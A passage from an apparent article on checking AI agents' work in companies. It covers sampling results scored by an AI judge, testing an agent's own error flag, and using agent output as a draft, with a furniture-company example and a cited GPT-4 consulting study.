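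Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combine sampling with a confidence score from an AI judge. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones, and the random sample shows how much the judge misses. A company can test an agent's own flag in the same way. In the example with 850 unflagged results, reading 85 would turn up about four errors, enough to show that the flag was not reliable on its own.

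When nobody can tell in time whether a result is right, as with much strategic advice, the company can still use the agent's work as a draft. The person using it must be able to make the decision without the agent, and must take from the draft only what they have checked or would defend themselves. This saves less time than the other methods, but the draft can include ideas and sources that the person would have missed.

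A draft can still do harm. The Boston Consulting Group consultants who had GPT-4's help were less likely than the others to get the difficult business case right, even though they were free to ignore it. As a precaution, the directors of the furniture company could write down their own view of the Polish market before reading the agent's, then focus their checking on the points where the two disagree.
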